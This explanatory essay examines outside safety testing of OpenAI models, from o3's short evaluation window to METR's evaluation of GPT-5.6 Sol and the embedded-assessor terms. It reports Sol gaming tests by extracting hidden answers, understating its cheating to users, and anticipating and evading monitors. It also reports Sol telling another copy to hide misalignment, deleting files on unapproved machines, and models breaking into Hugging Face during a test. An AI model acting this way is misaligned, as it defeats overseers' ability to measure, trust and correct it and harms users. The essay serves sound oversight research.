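The Financial Times' sources blamed "competitive pressures" from Meta, Google, xAI and others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told the newspaper that companies are under heavy pressure to race each other and that no regulation requires them to tell the public about dangerous capabilities. In *OpenAI #13*, Zvi blamed an overreaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose r1 model had attracted enormous attention that winter. He thought people wrongly saw DeepSeek as the leader, which put pressure on OpenAI to release models sooner. His review of o3 also mentions another commentator's guess that OpenAI had rushed the model out in response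 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of this is opinion from people who weren't involved in the decision. The Financial Times' sources were closer to it, but they were anonymous, and testers don't necessarily know why a company chose a release date.

OpenAI said better methods had made testing faster. Chen's 2026 memo suggests another reason, that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence." GPT-4.5 and o3 came out seven weeks apart, and a company on that schedule can't spend six months testing each model unless it tests several at once or delays their release. Both explanations are compatible with competitive pressure, since a company with no rivals would have less reason to train and release models so quickly. Most likely, competition set the pace and automation made it easier to keep up, but nothing in the public record shows how much each contributed.

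Outside testers may accept short periods because they rely on companies for access, a reason separate from competition. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side." He thought that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all resulted from this. A tester who considers three weeks too short can say so afterward, as METR did, or decline the work, but can't require the company to wait.

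### A minimum testing period or earlier tests

On the day OpenAI released o3, Adler published a proposal for a minimum testing period for the most advanced models, subtitled "When rushing wins, we all lose." A developer that chooses to test for an extra month now falls a month behind its rivals. A minimum that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. Two weeks later, Adler argued more generally that AI safety needs minimum practices and can't depend on companies competing to be the safest.

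The o3 evaluation shows that regulators setting a minimum testing period would need to decide whether it starts with the first checkpoint or the final version, and whether further training restarts it. They would also need to specify what access testers get, because otherwise a company could satisfy the rule with a long period of heavily restricted use. METR's three weeks without access to o3's chain of thought would have met a three-week minimum but still left open whether the model was sandbagging.

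The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the European Union's AI Act would soon require companies to test their most powerful models for safety, but it did not mention a minimum testing time. It said that in the United States and Britain, companies had made only voluntary commitments to let government institutes test their models.

METR had recommended a different change three months before o3. It thought testing before release was probably necessary, but wanted developers to start testing much earlier, forecast what their next models could do and avoid building models they could not handle safely. At a minimum, METR wrote, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before many of their own employees use a model. Earlier testing would ease the time shortage, since testers could prepare scaffolds on one checkpoint and use them on the next. It would also cover the risks of internal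 use, which a longer wait before release would not reduce.

OpenAI partly adopted this approach in its November 2025 policy on outside testing, which includes giving assessors access to early checkpoints. This makes the question about METR's o3 checkpoints more important, because early access helps assessors prepare but can't replace a check of the final model.

By July 2026, some evaluators thought release was the wrong deadline for safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already." Axios reported his remark a week after OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A longer test of the same kind would have given those models more time to cause harm unless OpenAI had also contained them better. Chan thought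 earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but that none would solve the problem of containing a system much smarter than the people who built the container.

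## METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as a comparison

On June 26, 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. OpenAI had given METR much of what METR lacked when it evaluated o3, including the raw chain of thought. But the model cheated so often that METR could not produce a time horizon it trusted.

### What OpenAI shared

Access had started to improve with GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI first answered METR's checklist of assurances about a model. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR considered three threats from GPT-5: automating AI research, replicating itself outside human control and strategic sabotage. METR disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement with legal review. It may have had similar terms for o3 in April 2025, only four months earlier.

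For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, regardless of when the companies released models. For the later Sol evaluation, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims in the exercise's questionnaire.

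METR describes its access to Sol in its post, and most of it corresponds to a gap in the o3 evaluation.

| Gap in the o3 evaluation | What METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol | Limit lifted? |
|---|---|---|
| No chain of thought | The model with its raw chain of thought | Yes |
| OpenAI mentions only "earlier checkpoints" | The final checkpoint | Yes |
| Limited information about the model | Questionnaire answers and information on internal incidents | Largely |
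| No forecast of the model's ability | OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks | Partly |
| Simple scaffolds and no elicitation | A guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Unclear |
| A "relatively short time" | No testing time stated | Unclear |

METR also received a "railfree" version of Sol. METR doesn't define the term, but this version presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. Removing safeguards helps an evaluator because a model can look less capable than it is if it refuses a task or a safety filter interrupts it.

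The benchmark scores are a weaker check than the forecast METR wanted for o3, because they depend on how the model behaves in tests, while a forecast made from the training plans would not. A model that deliberately underperformed on every test could produce a consistent set of low scores. For Sol, METR could at least look for signs of this in the model's reasoning.

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the guide should have helped METR run Sol in software designed for it. But METR compares Sol's cheating with that of other models on its own ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which a model reasons, acts and sees the result. METR doesn't say how much elicitation it did. Neither METR nor OpenAI says how long METR tested Sol, so the public knows less about the length of testing for Sol than for o3.

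### Why METR could not trust the time horizon

METR gives two examples of Sol's cheating. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the ReAct scaffold, but did not publish the rate.

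METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows the result of the earlier formula, with its illustrative slope of 1, for a task that takes a person a working week.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
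| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 87% |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress. For o3, counting cheating as success would have added only about five minutes, or less than a tenth of a doubling.

The effect on o3 was small because METR had found little cheating on HCAST and had many tasks near the limit of o3's ability. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to show where Sol starts to fail. On several of those, METR detected cheating in every attempt, so discarding the cheating left no data. The curve for long tasks therefore depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts. When METR discards them, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work, because so little data remains.

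The lowest and highest figures roughly bracket what Sol could do honestly. The lowest scores cheating as failure, which assumes that Sol could not have completed any of those attempts honestly, and the highest scores it as success, which assumes that Sol could have completed them all. Discarding the attempts probably favors the model. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks that were too hard for it, as Gui found with other coding models, METR would mostly be discarding attempts that would have failed. Any cheating that METR missed would make even the 11.3-hour figure too high.

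On the other hand, 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured at least four months earlier. METR's usual rule may therefore understate Sol's ability, though the confidence interval is too wide to be sure.

METR warned that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes results from the U.K. AI Security Institute that are consistent with this warning. In the institute's hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for the older GPT-5.5, so Sol's record on METR's tasks does not mean it cheats the most on every test.

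Because METR had no usable time horizon for Sol, it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the level above High in OpenAI's framework.

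This conclusion is plausible, but METR's measurements support it less than they could have supported a similar conclusion about o3. The measured horizon for o3 was so short that month-long tasks would have been out of its reach even if the measurement was far too low. For Sol, the highest of the three figures is longer than a working month. Part of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI, whose model was being evaluated, and the trend can't show whether a particular model is far above it.

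### Why METR found open misbehavior partly reassuring

METR reported that Sol had some "overt undesirable propensities," including cheating and concealing misbehavior, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI had shared. It argued that this was reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect these problems, it would probably also detect catastrophic misalignment, such as systematic power-seeking or a model faking its agreement with its developer's goals.

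METR credited three of OpenAI's practices:

- OpenAI did not train against the chain of thought, which reduced the pressure on the model to hide its intentions.
- It monitored internal use extensively, and this turned up relevant incidents.
- It told METR about those incidents.

The argument depends on worse tendencies being about as visible as the ones OpenAI caught. A model with a serious long-term plan would have more reason to be careful than one trying to finish a coding task, so catching the second kind is limited evidence that OpenAI would catch the first.

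Results in OpenAI's system card give mixed support to METR's emphasis on the chain of thought. The U.K. institute found that Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when summarizing its work for the user, while calling it cheating in its reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning remained effective, while monitors that saw only actions were much less reliable. But the institute also saw signs that Sol anticipated how it might be monitored, and in some cases Sol appeared to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. OpenAI found that Sol could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning in only 1.3% of cases when the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

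METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought this especially plausible because OpenAI's incidents included the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Apollo's tests of Sol show how hard such a change is to interpret. In 16% of samples, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol might be less aware of being tested or might just show that awareness less.

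METR's view could be proven wrong, although a skeptic might object that it treats visible misbehavior as reassuring and its absence as worrying. METR drew its reassurance from OpenAI's monitoring and training practices, which someone with enough access can check. A drop in misbehavior would be good news if an outsider could confirm that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide it. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot validate this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

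METR's argument also does little to reassure customers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* criticized METR for spending "a solid chunk" of a brief summary on reassurance. It also criticized OpenAI's advice that users supervise the model's work, arguing that inexperienced users probably won't notice a mistake until the damage is done. The incidents OpenAI published support this criticism. In one, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and wiped working files from them. OpenAI's monitor caught this, but Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

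### The publication terms

METR's post on Sol needed OpenAI's approval under a standard nondisclosure agreement. METR says they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not review its conclusions about safety or risk. METR also says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change it considered problematic.

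METR said its agreement with OpenAI gave the company the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" on which the public can rely. It still called the evaluation an excellent step forward and thought it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for sensitive details.

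OpenAI's legal right to block publication mattered more because METR had better access. METR could freely publish anything that used only public information, but its judgment of Sol's ability drew on benchmark scores from OpenAI, and its view of OpenAI's monitoring drew on internal incidents. OpenAI could have blocked either conclusion to the extent that it relied on information that was still private. The extracts from METR's o3 report rely mostly on METR's own tests, so a similar agreement would have given OpenAI less to block.

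### OpenAI's summary in the GPT-5.6 system card

OpenAI again summarized METR's findings in its system card, labeled the summary as its own and linked to METR's report. It used the same wording in the card for the limited preview, which began the day METR published its post, and in the July 9, 2026 version. The summary is one paragraph, much shorter than the one for o3. It appears in the section on AI self-improvement, directly after OpenAI's own tests, while METR's o3 results were in a separate chapter.

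| METR's post on Sol | System card | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Higher detected cheating rate than any public model on METR's ReAct scaffold | An "unusually high detected rate" | Softened |
| The time horizon is not a robust measurement | The same | Kept |
| Horizons of 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours | None | Omitted |
| METR had the raw chain of thought, the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | None | Omitted |
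| METR considered benchmark scores and incidents shared by OpenAI | The same | Kept |
| Sol would not enable fully automated AI research | The same | Kept |
| Open misbehavior is partly reassuring, and much less of it could be a bad sign | None | Omitted |
| Nondisclosure agreement, required approval and no formal oversight | None | Omitted |

OpenAI handled the main caveat better than it had for o3. The o3 card gave METR's time horizon without mentioning METR's doubts about it, while the GPT-5.6 Sol card reported the doubts. It left out METR's three figures, which is defensible because METR did not consider any of them robust. But "not robust" could describe an error of 20%, and readers of the card had no way to know that the figures differed by a factor of 24.

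OpenAI's omission of the publication terms is more serious. METR put the note on independence at the top of its post, so it evidently thought readers needed it to judge the rest. Someone who reads only the card learns that METR considered Sol unable to fully automate AI research, but not that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post. The card also leaves out METR's praise for OpenAI's safety practices, so not every omission favored OpenAI.

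OpenAI added an explanation that is not in METR's post, writing that the cheating may reflect "improved instruction following" and training meant to make the model more persistent. It marked this as its own view with "We believe." Persistence is a reasonable explanation for part of the behavior. OpenAI's internal tests also linked Sol's misbehavior to persistence, and the effect could be stronger when the system prompt emphasized persistence. Better instruction following is a less convincing cause, because METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows. Neither trait explains why Sol concealed what it had done.

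### Terms for embedded assessors

In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behavior, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes models' internal workings.

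*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of two planned assessments with METR. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed scope and examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run. This is much closer to the deep access METR said it would need to tell whether models were learning to evade detection. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

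Apollo and Transluce have each published terms that are more specific than METR's informal understanding on Sol.

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Redactions OpenAI may request | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
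| What the assessor may disclose about redactions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Further limit | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what it learns from employees | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The right to discuss redactions is valuable even if OpenAI redacts often, because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust a conclusion less. In an ordinary redacted report, they may not know that anything was removed. Transluce goes further in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, promising to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. But as far as Apollo and Transluce describe them, the new terms don't require OpenAI to repeat an assessor's complaints about access in its system cards.

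Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before findings become public. Security researchers often give companies this time so that nobody can exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A delay is harder to justify when the public needs the finding to judge a model already in use.

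Critics said the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

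Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including any about internal models, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.
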